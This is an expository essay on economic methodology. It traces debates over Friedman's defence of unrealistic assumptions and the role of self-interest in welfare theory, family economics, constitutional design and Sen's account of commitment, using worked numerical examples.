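Samuelson had tried to rid economics of untestable claims with his theory of revealed preference. He used the name "F-twist" for Friedman's doctrine that false assumptions do a theory no harm, or even count in its favour, when its predictions are good.

He objected on logical grounds. Any set of assumptions implies itself, so a theory's assumptions are among its consequences. A theory with a false assumption therefore has at least one false consequence.

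The assumption that people care only about their own money implies that shoppers will buy identical goods from the cheapest shop, which is roughly true, and that nobody will give money anonymously to strangers, which is false. Samuelson would keep the true part and discard the rest. On his view, the evidence from shops is a reason to believe the claim about shoppers, but it does not excuse the claim about strangers.

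Friedman had required a theory's consequences to be true only within the class of phenomena it is designed to explain. He also had an answer to the suggestion that economists keep only the confirmed part of a theory. The statement that leaves seek sunlight, he had pointed out, summarises an endless list of rules about trees on slopes, in forests and in the shade of buildings. Similarly, an economist who gave up the assumption of self-interest and kept only the confirmed rules about bread and petrol could not make predictions about a market not yet studied.

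This is the strongest argument for the F-twist, and it explains why economists find a false assumption so useful. But the assumption is useful because it is compact, not because it is false. When a summary covers more than the facts support, readers can't tell from it where it stops being reliable. Mäki adds that if falsehood were a merit, economists could improve their theories by assuming that businessmen try to make the largest possible losses. Friedman had guarded against this objection in a footnote, saying that an unrealistic assumption does not guarantee a significant theory.

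### How near is near enough?

Simon split the theory of the firm into three statements. The first is that businessmen want the largest possible profit, the second is that they can and do work out how to get it, and the third is that prices and quantities in the market settle at the levels that give firms the largest profit. In Friedman's view, the first two may be false so long as the third is true.

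Simon replied that nobody had observed whether the statement about the market is true. To check it, an investigator would have to know each firm's most profitable output, which is no easier for the investigator to discover than for the firm. Appealing to selection does not help, because we cannot identify the firms that maximised their profits and so cannot see whether they are the ones that survive. The statement about the market therefore has to rest on the statements about businessmen, and Simon thought the evidence was strongly against the claim that they make the necessary calculations. He wanted economists to find out how businessmen actually decide and to build the theory of markets on that.

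A defender can rightly answer that economists mostly test the theory on changes, and that they can see whether prices rise after a tax without knowing the best output for a cigarette company. But Alchian's hand-kneaders and Robbins's potters show that much weaker assumptions yield the same kind of prediction, so a successful forecast about a tax lends little support to the full theory.

Simon proposed replacing what he called Friedman's "principle of unreality" with a principle of continuity: if real conditions are close enough to the assumptions, the conclusions will be approximately right. On this view, Galileo could learn from assuming a perfect vacuum because real conditions sometimes come close to one. He saw unrealistic assumptions as a drawback that scientists accept because they cannot calculate with everything at once.

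How accurate an assumption must be for a model to predict well depends on how people's actions combine. Suppose that 99 of 100 wheat farmers sell to the highest bidder and one keeps his whole crop off the market on principle. The market has 1% less wheat, so a model that assumes all 100 are selfish is only slightly wrong. Now suppose that a railway needs strips of land from 100 owners and cannot go around any of them. If 99 will sell for a good price and one will not sell his parents' farm for any sum, the line is never built. The assumption of selfishness is as accurate as it was for the farmers, but the model wrongly predicts that the railway will get all the land it needs.

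### Looking under the hood

Friedman's argument can withstand these criticisms if economists want only predictive success. Hausman (1992), in *Why look under the hood?*, accepts that premise for the sake of argument and claims that Friedman's conclusion still does not follow.

Hausman reconstructs Friedman's reasoning as follows. A good hypothesis predicts well in the area it is meant for, so the only test of a hypothesis is whether it predicts well there. Anything else about it, including whether its assumptions are true, is therefore irrelevant.

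By the same reasoning, a test drive would be the only relevant test of a used car, because a good used car is one that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably. Nothing a mechanic found under the hood would matter. Hardly anybody would buy a car on that advice. The goal may be the right one, but a test drive is only a small sample of how the car will perform, and a mechanic can learn something about the rest. If we could observe the car's whole future, we would have no reason to open the hood.

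Hausman compares examining a theory's assumptions to having a mechanic inspect a used car. The mechanic's opinion is most useful when the car has broken down or the buyer wants to use it somewhere new. Some faults will not matter, such as a broken air-conditioner in Alaska, and Hausman agrees that a long record of good service makes inspection less important. But economists find it difficult to interpret their test drives, the tests of a theory's predictions, because so many things change at once, and he thinks this gives them even more reason to look inside.

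Friedman accepted part of this. He wrote that a hypothesis's success in explaining one kind of phenomenon gives some confidence that it will explain another, depending on how closely related the two are. His example was the hypothesis that employers in competitive industries will discriminate by race only if their workers or customers want them to. He thought economists would find this plausible because the "single-minded pursuit of pecuniary self-interest" had worked well in their other hypotheses, while sociologists would be more suspicious because it had played little part in theirs. He also valued interviews with businessmen as a source of new hypotheses, though not as tests. Picchio reports in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered* that Friedman added the section with most of these concessions to a later draft, apparently after criticism from George Stigler and Arthur Burns.

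One of Friedman's own examples seems to give a model's assumptions a larger role than he conceded. He said that economists would doubtless have recognised in advance that perfect competition was the wrong model for cigarette firms under wartime price control. They could have known this only by comparing the model's assumptions with what the firms wanted and how they sold their cigarettes.

Picchio finds a larger example in Friedman's presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve. On the usual account, which some historians dispute, many economists thought that governments could accept more inflation in exchange for more jobs. The curve had predicted well, so by the standard of the 1953 essay there was little reason to ask why it held.

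Friedman argued that the trade-off between unemployment and inflation depended on what workers believe. Suppose that a government lets prices rise by 5% and that wages go up by 3%. Workers who expect stable prices think they are getting a 3% rise, so more of them take jobs. Employers, who can see what their own goods sell for, find labour about 2% cheaper and hire more workers. Once workers notice that prices have risen, they demand wages that keep up, and the extra jobs disappear while the inflation stays. Friedman therefore predicted that the trade-off would be temporary, and in the recession of 1973 to 1975 unemployment and inflation rose together.

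When Friedman gave the address, his warning was persuasive because it offered a more believable account of how workers form their expectations. A defender of the 1953 essay could say that he was following his own advice to critics by offering a rival theory with better predictions, but those predictions had not yet come true.

### Self-interest in a wheat market, a family and a jury

In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave argued that Friedman had confused three kinds of assumption. A physicist who says "assume there is no air" may mean that the air has too little effect to matter. This is a *negligibility* assumption, and it can be true even when air is present. She may instead mean that her theory holds only where there is no air, which is a *domain* assumption. Or she may mean to ignore air in the first stage of a calculation and account for it in the next, which is a *heuristic* assumption.

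Musgrave's division removes most of the paradox from Friedman's sentence about significant theories. The more factors a theory can correctly treat as negligible, the more it explains with little, as Friedman said. But a negligibility assumption is then true, so it is unrealistic only in the harmless sense. For domain assumptions, the relationship is the reverse of what Friedman said. If a theory applies only to perfectly selfish people, the fewer of them there are, the less it can explain.

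"People are self-interested" can be a claim of any of these kinds, and the table shows what each would mean in three settings.

| | Price of wheat | Spending in a family | Verdict of a jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligibility** | Farmers' other motives hardly move the price | Parents' love hardly affects what they buy | Jurors' sense of duty hardly affects how they vote |
| **Domain** | The model covers only markets where sellers look for the best price | The model does not cover families | The model does not cover verdicts |
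| **Heuristic** | Start with selfish sellers, then add loyalty to particular buyers | Start with selfish parents, then add concern for children | Start with jurors who want to go home, then add duty |

The negligibility claim is plausible for the price of wheat. If one farmer in 50 gave a tenth of his crop to a food bank, and none of it replaced wheat that people would have bought, the market would lose 0.2% of its supply. A farmer who wants to help consumers in general can do little by selling cheaply to a grain merchant, who will resell at the market price. The claim concerns only the price of wheat, so it does not imply that the same farmers will refuse to help a neighbour bring in his harvest.

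The negligibility claim is plainly false for families, because much of what parents buy is for people who will never pay them back. An economist who wants to keep the self-interest model can say that families lie outside its domain, which is honest but leaves the economist with nothing to say about them. The heuristic version is more promising because it lets an economist start with a selfish parent and then add a term for the child's welfare, as Edgeworth did for sympathetic bargainers.

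Juries are a harder case for the self-interest model. Suppose that eleven jurors want to convict and the twelfth has doubts. She earns $200 a day at work and $50 a day as a juror, so each day she holds out costs her $150, and the verdict won't affect her income. The model predicts that she will give in at once. It also predicts that the other eleven would have agreed to whichever verdict came quickest, so the evidence would hardly matter. If duty keeps jurors arguing about the evidence, it cannot be negligible. Yet the same model might predict other things about juries quite well, such as whether fewer people ask to be excused when the pay goes up.

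The status of the self-interest assumption depends on the question as well as the institution. Musgrave noticed that it can also change over time, when critics refute a negligibility assumption and the theorist keeps the wording but reinterprets it as a limit on where the theory applies. Friedman's test works only if economists say which phenomena the self-interest model is meant to explain before they see the results.

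### Tool, truth or ideal type

Scholars still disagree about what Friedman thought a theory is. On the most common reading he was an instrumentalist, meaning that he treated theories as tools for prediction and did not ask whether they were true. Picchio traces this reading to Nagel, and in 1979 Lawrence Boland defended it, claiming that every critic of the essay had misunderstood a perfectly logical position. Nagel had already seen a difficulty with it. If theories are only tools, they are neither true nor false, and nobody needs to defend them for being unrealistic.

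Mäki thinks the essay is a mixture from which readers can take what they like, and he reconstructs it as a realist work, which treats theories as attempts to describe how the world really is. He points to passages where Friedman says that science looks for a simple structure beneath varied appearances, and that costs belong in a theory because they make a difference to business. On this reading, scientists use predictions to find out which causes are important. Mäki admits that he is partly rewriting the essay to match his own convictions.

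Hoyningen-Huene thinks economists shouldn't have to choose between treating models as tools and treating them as true, since physicists use false models every day without taking a side. He reads Friedman's assumptions as ideal types in Max Weber's sense, which are deliberately exaggerated pictures of one aspect of social life that a researcher compares with messier real cases. Weber's example was a market with free competition and strictly rational conduct. On this reading, an economist can put *Homo economicus* into a model without believing that people are like that, and then see how well the model does.

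Friedman used the phrase "ideal types" and, as a student in the 1930s, attended a seminar on Weber given by the economist Frank Knight. According to Galbács (2019), *Friedman's instrumentalism in F53. A Weberian reading*, Friedman soon lost interest and came only occasionally. Galbács accepts the comparison with Weber but concludes from it that Friedman was an instrumentalist. Weber and Knight exaggerated a motive that they believed people really have, and so kept a link between the model and the causes of behaviour. Friedman removed that link by saying that firms need only act as if they calculated. Galbács also notes that Friedman approved of the label "instrumentalist".

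Friedman's practice as an economist fits Mäki's realist reading better than the instrumentalist label he accepted, since in 1968 he wanted to know why a successful formula worked. The two readings differ over what counts as evidence about self-interest. If the model is only a tool for forecasting wheat prices, a survey showing that farmers are generous is irrelevant to it. If the model is meant to identify gain as the main cause of what farmers do in the market, the survey is directly relevant, although generous farmers might still sell to the highest bidder.

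## Where economists kept or dropped self-interest: markets, families and politics, 1951 to 1985

Generous farmers may sell their wheat to the highest bidder like anyone else, but whether the market then serves them well depends on what they care about. Between 1951 and 1985 economists kept the assumption of self-interest in the theory of markets and dropped it for at least one member of the family. In politics some of them kept it while admitting that it might be false.

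### What the first welfare theorem assumes

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, working separately, proved general versions of what is now called the first welfare theorem. The theorem says that in a competitive equilibrium, no rearrangement of the goods could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply matches demand when everyone takes the prices as given and buys what they like best within their income. In 1954 Arrow and Debreu jointly showed that such an equilibrium exists under very general conditions, for example when everyone starts with some of every good to sell.

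In their model, person i has a utility function uᵢ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the list of goods that person i consumes. People may want anything for themselves, but their utility does not depend on what others have. The proof for an economy without firms depends on this assumption.

1. Suppose a rearrangement makes Ann better off and nobody worse off.
2. Ann's new goods must cost more than her income, or she would already have bought them.
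3. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their incomes. If they cost less, their owner could have bought them and spent the change on something better still.
4. So the new arrangement costs more than everybody's income added together. But it contains the same goods as before, and at market prices those goods are worth exactly that sum, which is a contradiction.

Steps 2 and 3 assume that only Ann's own goods determine whether she is at least as well off. If she can gain from what somebody else receives, her own new goods may cost less than her income, and the proof fails.

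A 2009 draft by Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues contains an example with two donors and one poor person. In a version in pounds, each donor has £90 and the poor person has nothing. Each donor values a pound in the poor person's hands as much as two-thirds of a pound in his own, and is indifferent to the other donor. Giving away £1 brings a donor only about 67 pence worth of satisfaction, so he gives nothing, whatever the other donor does.

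Now suppose that both agree to give £30. Each donor keeps £60 and values the poor person's £60 at £40, which makes £100 in all, against £90 before. The poor person gains too, so the market left all three worse off than they needed to be. Each donor would like the other to give but would rather keep his own money, so these two benevolent people are in a prisoner's dilemma. They need a binding agreement, such as a tax that both would vote for.

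### When concern for others leaves no trace in prices

The published version, *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011), gives the conditions under which people who care about others still buy and sell as if they did not. A person's preferences are *separable* if his total utility is V(m(x), others), where m(x) is his satisfaction from his own goods, x, "others" is everything that other people have or could have, and V rises with m. Under some technical conditions, his purchases depend only on prices and his own income if and only if his preferences are separable.

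Edgeworth's sympathetic bargainer has separable preferences, because he adds a fraction of Friday's pleasure to his own. That fraction changed the outcome of the coconut bargain, since every coconut Crusoe took was one that Friday lost. A shopper with the same preferences in a large market cannot move the price, and his choice of loaf leaves everybody else's goods as they were. Their happiness is the same whatever he buys, so he buys what suits him best. A woman who loses her taste for beef when her neighbours are hungry does not have separable preferences, and her shopping will change with their fortunes.

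If everybody's preferences are separable, prices and purchases match those of an economy of egoists with the same tastes in goods. Market data then can't show whether people are kind, envious or indifferent. Friedman's defenders therefore have a precise reason to expect the self-interest model to predict prices well, but also a reason not to treat its success as evidence of selfishness.

The result assumes that everyone prefers more for himself, so it excludes anyone who dislikes being better off than others so much that he would rather have less. It also assumes that consumers buy only for themselves, so it does not cover the driver who sends his savings to a famine charity. Finally, it assumes that firms maximise profit. Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that many small shareholders who envy one large shareholder might vote against this, because the profits matter little to them and a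 great deal to him.

The second welfare theorem says that a market can reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributes income suitably. The theorem still holds when people care about others, provided that any extra goods could be shared out in a way that pleases everyone. Without this condition, throwing away a whole harvest can be efficient. Suppose that two people each value their own satisfaction minus twice the other's. If the first receives 3 units, the second needs 6 to make up for it, and the first then needs 12. Any division of the harvest therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than if both had nothing.

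### Should concern for others count as welfare?

Economists who want to judge policies, and not only predict prices, have to decide whether to count the donors' concern. Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that they should not, because doing so would count some people's consumption twice. Suppose Ann is fond of Bob and nobody is fond of Carl. Giving Bob £10 pleases both Bob and Ann, while giving it to Carl pleases only Carl, so adding up all the pleasure favours giving money to popular people.

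Mori's *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) reaches a similar position from a principle of liberty. If two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. If Bob wants to go hang-gliding and everyone else would rather he stayed on the ground, society should rank his going above his staying. Given some technical assumptions about choice under risk, Mori proves that society must then rank all outcomes by a weighted sum of people's satisfaction with their own lives, so concern for others can influence only the weights.

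Mori also proposes a way to set the weights. Suppose Ann weighs her own interests against Bob's at 4 to 1, Bob weighs Ann's against his own at 1 to 4, and Carl weighs Ann's against Bob's at 8 to 1. Society's ratio is the geometric mean of the three, the cube root of 4 × ¼ × 8, which is 2, so Ann's interests count twice as much as Bob's. The method requires everyone to care at least a little about everyone else, which Mori admits is a strong assumption.

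The case of the two donors shows a drawback of the principle. If society counts a pound equally whoever has it, their pact only moves £60 from two people to a third and achieves nothing, although all three want it. Mori accepts that society will sometimes reject what everybody prefers. According to Mori, a 2026 paper by Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio instead requires society to approve whatever makes everyone better off in their own judgment, and finds that people's concerns for others then almost entirely determine society's ranking. Leaving those concerns out of the utility function, as Arrow and Debreu did, is therefore a choice that matters when the question is about welfare.

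### One altruist in the family

Families were the obvious place for economists to put concern for others back into their models. In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) considers a family in which one member, the "head", cares enough about the others to give them money.

Suppose a parent earns 100 and a selfish child earns 20. The parent gives the child's pleasure half the weight of his own, as Edgeworth's coefficient allows, and each person's pleasure is the logarithm of what he has to spend. If the parent ends with p and the child with c, the parent maximises ln p + ½ ln c, where p + c = 120. The solution is p = 2c, so the parent keeps 80 and the child ends with 40, a third of the total. The parent gives whatever brings the child up to a third, here 20.

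It follows that the child should care about the family's total income and not about his own.

| What happens | Parent earns | Child earns | Total | Child ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 100 | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| Child gains 5 at a cost of 10 to the parent | 90 | 25 | 115 | 38.3 |
| Child gives up 5 and the parent gains 10 | 110 | 15 | 125 | 41.7 |
| Child loses 10 through bad luck | 100 | 10 | 110 | 36.7 |

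The child ends up richer if he makes a sacrifice for the parent and poorer if he takes from the parent, because the parent then reduces the gift by more than the child took. Becker called this the "rotten kid" theorem. The parent has not threatened the child or promised him anything, and the child has not become any kinder. In the last row, the parent absorbs two-thirds of the child's loss, so the arrangement also works as insurance.

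Becker extended the argument to charity by treating a donor and the people he helps as a "synthetic family". If the parent's income rises by 10% to 110, the child's share of the family's total income rises to 43.3, so the gift rises from 20 to 23.3, or nearly 17%. Becker therefore expected donors' gifts to rise faster than their incomes. He cited estimates from American giving in 1962, in which giving was 1.3% to 3.1% higher for each 1% of extra income, depending on the income class.

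Becker also expected gifts to fall when recipients became better off, and reported that a study of American giving from 1929 to 1966 had found this. A theory in which the donor likes giving for its own sake, as he might like wine, implies neither result. The donor is consistent and unselfish in both theories. They differ only in the donor's ends, so the predictions come from Becker's account of those ends.

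### Where rotten kids stay rotten

The theorem holds only while the parent gives the child money. If the child earns 50 and the parent 70, the parent would like the child to have 40 and so gives nothing. The child can then gain 5 by doing something that costs the parent 10, and keep the whole gain.

Even when the parent is giving, the result is fragile. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, proves it for a family that consumes a single good and says it fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism", such as letting the child care about leisure.

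Suppose the child can loaf, and each pound is worth 20% more to him if he has time to enjoy it. (The example is not Bergstrom's.) Loafing cuts the family's income from 120 to 110. The parent still gives him a third, so he gets 36.7, which is worth 44 to him, more than the 40 he would get by working. The parent's share falls from 80 to 73.3. Both would do better if the child worked and received 45, leaving 75 for the parent. But once the child has worked, the parent would rather give him only 40, and the child knows it. To get the better outcome, the parent has to make a binding promise, which the original theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

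Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, found the condition the theorem needs. An action may bring any family member a fixed amount of pleasure or pain, but if it changes what a pound is worth, it must do so by the same proportion for everyone. Loafing breaks this condition because it makes money more valuable to the child alone.

Saving also causes difficulty for the theorem, because a child who expects help next year may spend too much this year and then be in need. In 1975 James Buchanan, an economist who wrote mainly about politics, had described the general problem as the Samaritan's dilemma, in which help invites people to take advantage of it. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, observes that the dilemma and the theorem imply conflicting advice for altruists. Becker had also argued that the head of a family would refuse to move to another city if the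 others lost more income than he gained. Bergstrom reports that Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak later showed that the theorem fails dramatically for all-or-nothing choices like this one.

One loving parent is therefore not generally enough to make a selfish family behave well.

### The same tastes for everyone

An economist who can always say that tastes differ or have changed risks the tautology that worried Stigler. In 1977 he and Becker tried to rule out such explanations in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Latin for "there is no arguing about tastes". They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes.

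Suppose that an hour of listening to music costs £10 in money and time. A novice gets one unit of enjoyment from it and a practised listener gets two, so a unit costs the novice £10 and the practised listener £5. On this account, someone who listens more over the years does so because he has become better at producing enjoyment, which lowers its price, and his tastes have not changed. Wicksteed's doctor, who comes to care how his patients get on, might likewise have acquired a skill rather than a new end.

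The proposal usefully makes economists look for a cause before they announce a change of taste. But nobody can observe the listener's units of enjoyment, so what is described as a change in his skill may be a change in his taste. The proposal is not neutral about ends either. It allows for altruism, but it makes the strong claim that people have much the same underlying wants. It also doesn't specify how much of that common taste is concern for others, so Stigler still had to decide how selfish people are.

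### Stigler's prediction

He answered in his Tanner Lectures at Harvard (1980). He began with his somewhat selfish economic man, who also cares about his family and close friends.

Stigler then predicted what systematic tests would find in cases where self-interest conflicts with ethical values that people profess. Self-interest would win "most of the time in fact", but it would lose in a number of cases that was "not negligible", and those cases might depend on the kind of people involved. He based the prediction on economists' findings that self-interest prevailed in markets and in studies of marriage, childbearing, crime and religion.

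Neither ground is very strong. Stigler believed that ethics and self-interest seldom conflict, because honesty is usually profitable. He quoted Adam Smith's remark that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day loses more by appearing to be a cheat than he can gain by cheating, while ambassadors, who seldom deal with the same country twice, are less scrupulous. If that is right, an honest dealer's conduct fits both theories and so is not evidence for either. Stigler also quoted Archbishop Whately's observation that a man who is honest only because it is the best policy is not an honest man.

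The most useful cases for testing self-interest are those in which people would gain by cheating. Stigler could offer only one, a half-remembered experiment in which somebody scattered stamped, addressed envelopes containing small sums of money in the street. As he recalled it, finders posted more of the envelopes when the addressee was a charity, but kept most of the money. He admitted that the test gave no information about the finders. Soon afterwards, economists began to collect better evidence in laboratories.

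Still, evidence can count against Stigler's claim. Its weak point is the phrase "most of the time", because he did not say how often self-interest would have to lose before he gave the claim up.

### Every man a knave

In "Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis", a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended the self-interest model in politics without making any such prediction. They wanted to compare sets of rules, such as a constitution that lets governments run deficits and one that does not.

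They first asked for consistency. An economist who assumes that people are greedy in markets and public-spirited in government cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the different rules or the different assumptions. Consistency only requires using the same model in both places, so an economist could also achieve it by assuming a little benevolence everywhere.

They defend their choice of the selfish model with an analogy. A woman who hires a builder will probably pick one she trusts. When her lawyer drafts the contract, he still asks what a dishonest builder could get away with, because the contract exists to deal with that possibility. He need not believe that builders are dishonest, or even that this one might be. In the same way, someone who designs a constitution to stop officials abusing their power has to ask what a selfish official would do under it, because assuming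 that officials are kind would leave out the problem the constitution is meant to solve.

Brennan and Buchanan drew on the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume reported that political writers held that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics" and "false in fact". His explanation relied more on facts than Brennan and Buchanan's did. He thought people behave worse in groups because a man's party will approve of whatever serves it, so honour no longer restrains him. Since the majority decides, a selfish majority makes the whole assembly act selfishly.

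### How much worse than average?

Brennan and Buchanan also argued that even if only some officials are selfish, a designer who plans for the average official will underestimate the harm, because harm grows faster than selfishness.

They used the example of monopolies. Suppose that each unit of a good costs £20 to make and that 100 − p people will buy one at price p (the numbers are not theirs). A monopolist who wants the largest profit charges £60, and one who serves the public charges £20. Society loses ½(p − 20)² because some buyers who would have paid more than the cost go without. The loss is £800 under the selfish monopolist and zero under the other. If half of all monopolists are selfish, the average loss is £400. A model that treats every monopolist as average, charging £40, gives a loss of only £200.

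So a designer does need a model more cynical than the average, but the argument does not justify one as cynical as *Homo economicus*. The single price that gives the right loss of £400 is about £48, which is nearer to the average of £40 than to the selfish £60. If only one monopolist in ten is selfish, the true average loss is £80. The model of the average monopolist gives £8, a tenth of the true figure, and the selfish model gives £800, ten times the true figure. A designer who knows the mixture can calculate the loss from it directly and needs neither model.

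### Contagious selfishness

Brennan and Buchanan next argue that a few selfish people can make the rest behave selfishly. In one game that fits their description, two people each get $30 if both cooperate and $20 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $31 and the other gets nothing. Each person also values a dollar for the other as much as ten cents for himself.

Such a mild altruist cooperates with a cooperator, because he gets 33 by cooperating and 31 by defecting. He defects against a defector, because he gets 22 by defecting and 3.1 by cooperating. When he cannot tell which kind he faces, he does better by cooperating only if he thinks the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least 90%. Everyone may therefore defect in a population where 85% of people are mild altruists and the rest are selfish. Brennan and Buchanan concluded that institutions should not depend on goodwill, which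 may be common and still not show in how people behave.

They also expected power to attract the wrong people. In an auction for a monopoly, the highest bidder is likely to be the one who means to exploit it most. They argued that political office similarly goes to those who value power most.

These claims about how people behave are plausible, but they depend on circumstances. If the mild altruists can recognise one another, or if the penalty for trusting a cheat is small, cooperation survives in the same calculation.

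### Where the worst case misleads

The defence does not require people to be generally selfish, but it does depend on how many officials are knaves and how much harm or good officials would do if left free. Brennan and Buchanan acknowledged that a strict rule also stops good officials from doing good. A law that requires a balanced budget may prevent a vote-buying deficit, but it may also prevent a far-sighted government from spending in a slump. Suppose a knave left free would do £100 million of harm, a good official left free would do £30 million of good, and the rule prevents both. The rule is worth having only if more than about 23% of officials are knaves. The contract with the builder avoids this difficulty because an honest builder loses little by signing it.

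Selfishness may not be the worst case either. Rules that make good conduct profitable can restrain a selfish official, who will respond to a fine or a salary, but not a fanatic who will accept any personal loss to harm his enemies. Hume wrote that men will go to greater lengths for a party than for their private interest alone, and Brennan and Buchanan themselves described a man who spends a fifth of his income on hurting somebody else.

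Critics add that rules written for knaves may turn decent people into knaves. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, a *Public Choice* article, argues in response that politics corrupts people under any constitution, and that strict constraints cultivate virtue better than lax ones. This is also a claim about how rules affect character, so it too needs evidence.

Hume's own example depends on some people who are not knaves. He thought the House of Commons had enough power to take over the rest of the British government, and that the crown held it back by offering MPs jobs and honours. But he said the crown could do this only with the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

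## Sen's objection that consistent choice leaves out commitment, from 1977

The self-interest model leaves out the honest members on whom Hume's Parliament depended. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who later won the Nobel prize, thought that the consistency model does not properly account for them either. He argued this in a 1976 Oxford lecture, which he published as *Rational Fools* (1977).

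### Why the egoist survived

Sen began with a puzzle about Edgeworth, who called self-interest the first principle of economics but thought that most people were impure egoists. Every economist has to simplify, but Sen wondered why anyone would build a theory on an assumption about people that they themselves believed to be fundamentally wrong.

Edgeworth thought concern for everybody's happiness was too weak to compete with self-interest in war and trade, so he settled on egoism. Sen replied that there are other possibilities, because families, friends, neighbours, colleagues and social classes lie between oneself and the whole of mankind. A docker who refuses to cross a picket line may be neither looking after himself nor trying to maximise the happiness of the world.

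Edgeworth's model assumed selfishness partly because of the question it addressed. Victorian thinkers such as Herbert Spencer and Henry Sidgwick argued about how far selfish behaviour would bring about the general good. An economist answering that question has to put selfish people into the model, whether or not real people are selfish.

Sen found the same question behind the 1971 passage by Arrow and Hahn that Hudík lists among his exceptions. They observed that common sense would expect chaos from an economy run on individual greed, whereas economists since Adam Smith had expected order. They asked whether the economists' claim was true and "whether it could be true". Sen did not object to this as theory, although he remarked that people who bring nothing to the market may leave it with nothing. But he thought that economic models still took their picture of people from an old hypothetical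 question, and that nobody had chosen that picture for its realism.

### Egoism by definition

Economists can also make everybody selfish by choosing their definitions carefully. The argument goes as follows.

1. A woman chooses x when she could have had y.
2. She has therefore revealed a preference for x over y.
3. Her utility function gives x a higher number than y.
4. Utility measures how well off she is, so she has chosen what is best for herself.

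If a person's interests are defined by her choices, she always pursues her own interests as long as she chooses consistently. Sen called this "definitional egoism". He pointed out that an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a militant fighting for his class all appear to maximise their own utility in "this enchanted world of definitions".

Step 4 introduces the egoism. The first three steps give only the consistency model, which Becker and Robbins could accept without calling anyone selfish.

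Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had answered a similar argument in his sermons at the Rolls Chapel, published in 1726. His opponents held that a man always acts from self-love, because whatever he does satisfies one of his desires. Butler agreed that the desire belongs to the man and that satisfying it pleases him. But a hungry man wants food, and a kind man wants his neighbour to do well, and each gets pleasure from success only because he already wanted something besides the pleasure. Butler added that if we called every action self-love, we would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his own advantage from one who ruins himself for a friend.

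A defender of neutrality about ends can agree with Butler and refuse to take step 4. But economists take it when they judge policies. The first welfare theorem shows that in a competitive equilibrium nobody can move up their own ranking without somebody else moving down theirs. To conclude that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off, an economist has to assume that people rank options by how well off they would be.

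Sen wrote that Arrow and Hahn avoided the issue of whether people are egoists, while the revealed preference approach looked more like evasion. He was borrowing the distinction from taxation, where avoidance is legal and evasion is not. He thought the revealed preference approach assumed too little, because it ignored every source of information about people except their choices, and too much, because it overlooked how often a choice is a compromise between one's own welfare and other things.

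### Sympathy and commitment

Sen then distinguished two ways of caring about others. If hearing about the torture of strangers makes you sick, that is *sympathy*. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is *commitment*. He defined a committed choice as one that a person expects to leave him with less welfare than an available alternative.

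Suppose Tom can keep £20 or give it to famine relief (the example is not Sen's). If he keeps it, his welfare is 10. If the famine distresses him so much that giving would raise his welfare to 12, he gives out of sympathy. If giving would lower his welfare to 8 and he gives anyway because he thinks he ought to, he acts from commitment.

In an intermediate case, Tom's welfare would rise to 12 if he gave, but he would have given even if it had fallen to 8. Sen widened his definition of commitment to include this case, since Tom's own welfare is not his reason for giving. He admitted that such cases are hard to identify, even in oneself, because people do not always know what they would have done in other circumstances.

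The charity's accounts show £20 from Tom in all three cases, so we would have to change something else to tell the cases apart. If Tom gave only out of sympathy, and could forget the famine by switching the television channel, he would switch it and keep his money.

Economists could accommodate sympathy fairly easily. In Becker's model, a loving parent gets pleasure from what the child has, and so pursues his own satisfaction when he gives. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, credited Becker with broadening the content of self-interest, but complained that people in such models still pursue only that. Commitment is harder to accommodate because it breaks the link between what people choose and what is good for them.

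### Is sympathy selfish?

Sen wrote that acting from sympathy is egoistic "in an important sense", because the sympathetic person shares others' pleasure and pain. In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) thinks commentators have passed over this claim too quickly. He separates sympathy as a feeling from sympathy as a reason for acting. A woman who hears that her brother's operation went well is happier, but she has not acted, so it makes no sense to ask whether her motive was selfish.

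The question arises only when she does something for her brother. On Peacock's reading, she acts from sympathy in Sen's sense only if she does it to gain welfare for herself and would not have done it otherwise. If she drives him to hospital and feels relieved, she is an egoist only if she did it for the relief. Butler made a similar point.

Peacock also distinguishes wanting to feel better from wanting to feel as good as possible. Suppose Tom gives only for a warm glow worth 3 to him, when an evening at the cinema would have been worth 5. He expects less welfare than he could have had, so his gift fits Sen's first definition of commitment, although his aim is selfish. Peacock concludes that Sen has to define commitment by the person's reason, which must be one that would move him whether the choice raised his own welfare, lowered it or left it unchanged.

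This repairs the definition, but it makes commitment even harder for an economist to observe. Tom's behaviour is also a little odd if all he wants from his £20 is a glow. He could have spent it at the cinema, and one natural explanation for why he didn't is that he wanted to help.

Less convincingly, Peacock argues that a person who is happy about a false report of someone's good fortune does not feel sympathy in Sen's sense, because Sen's definition links the actual welfare of two people. That follows Sen's wording, but people act on false news just as they do on true news.

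### Two boys and two apples

Two boys find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B at once takes the large apple. When A complains that this was unfair, B asks which one A would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says A. B replies that A has no reason to complain, because he got the smaller one.

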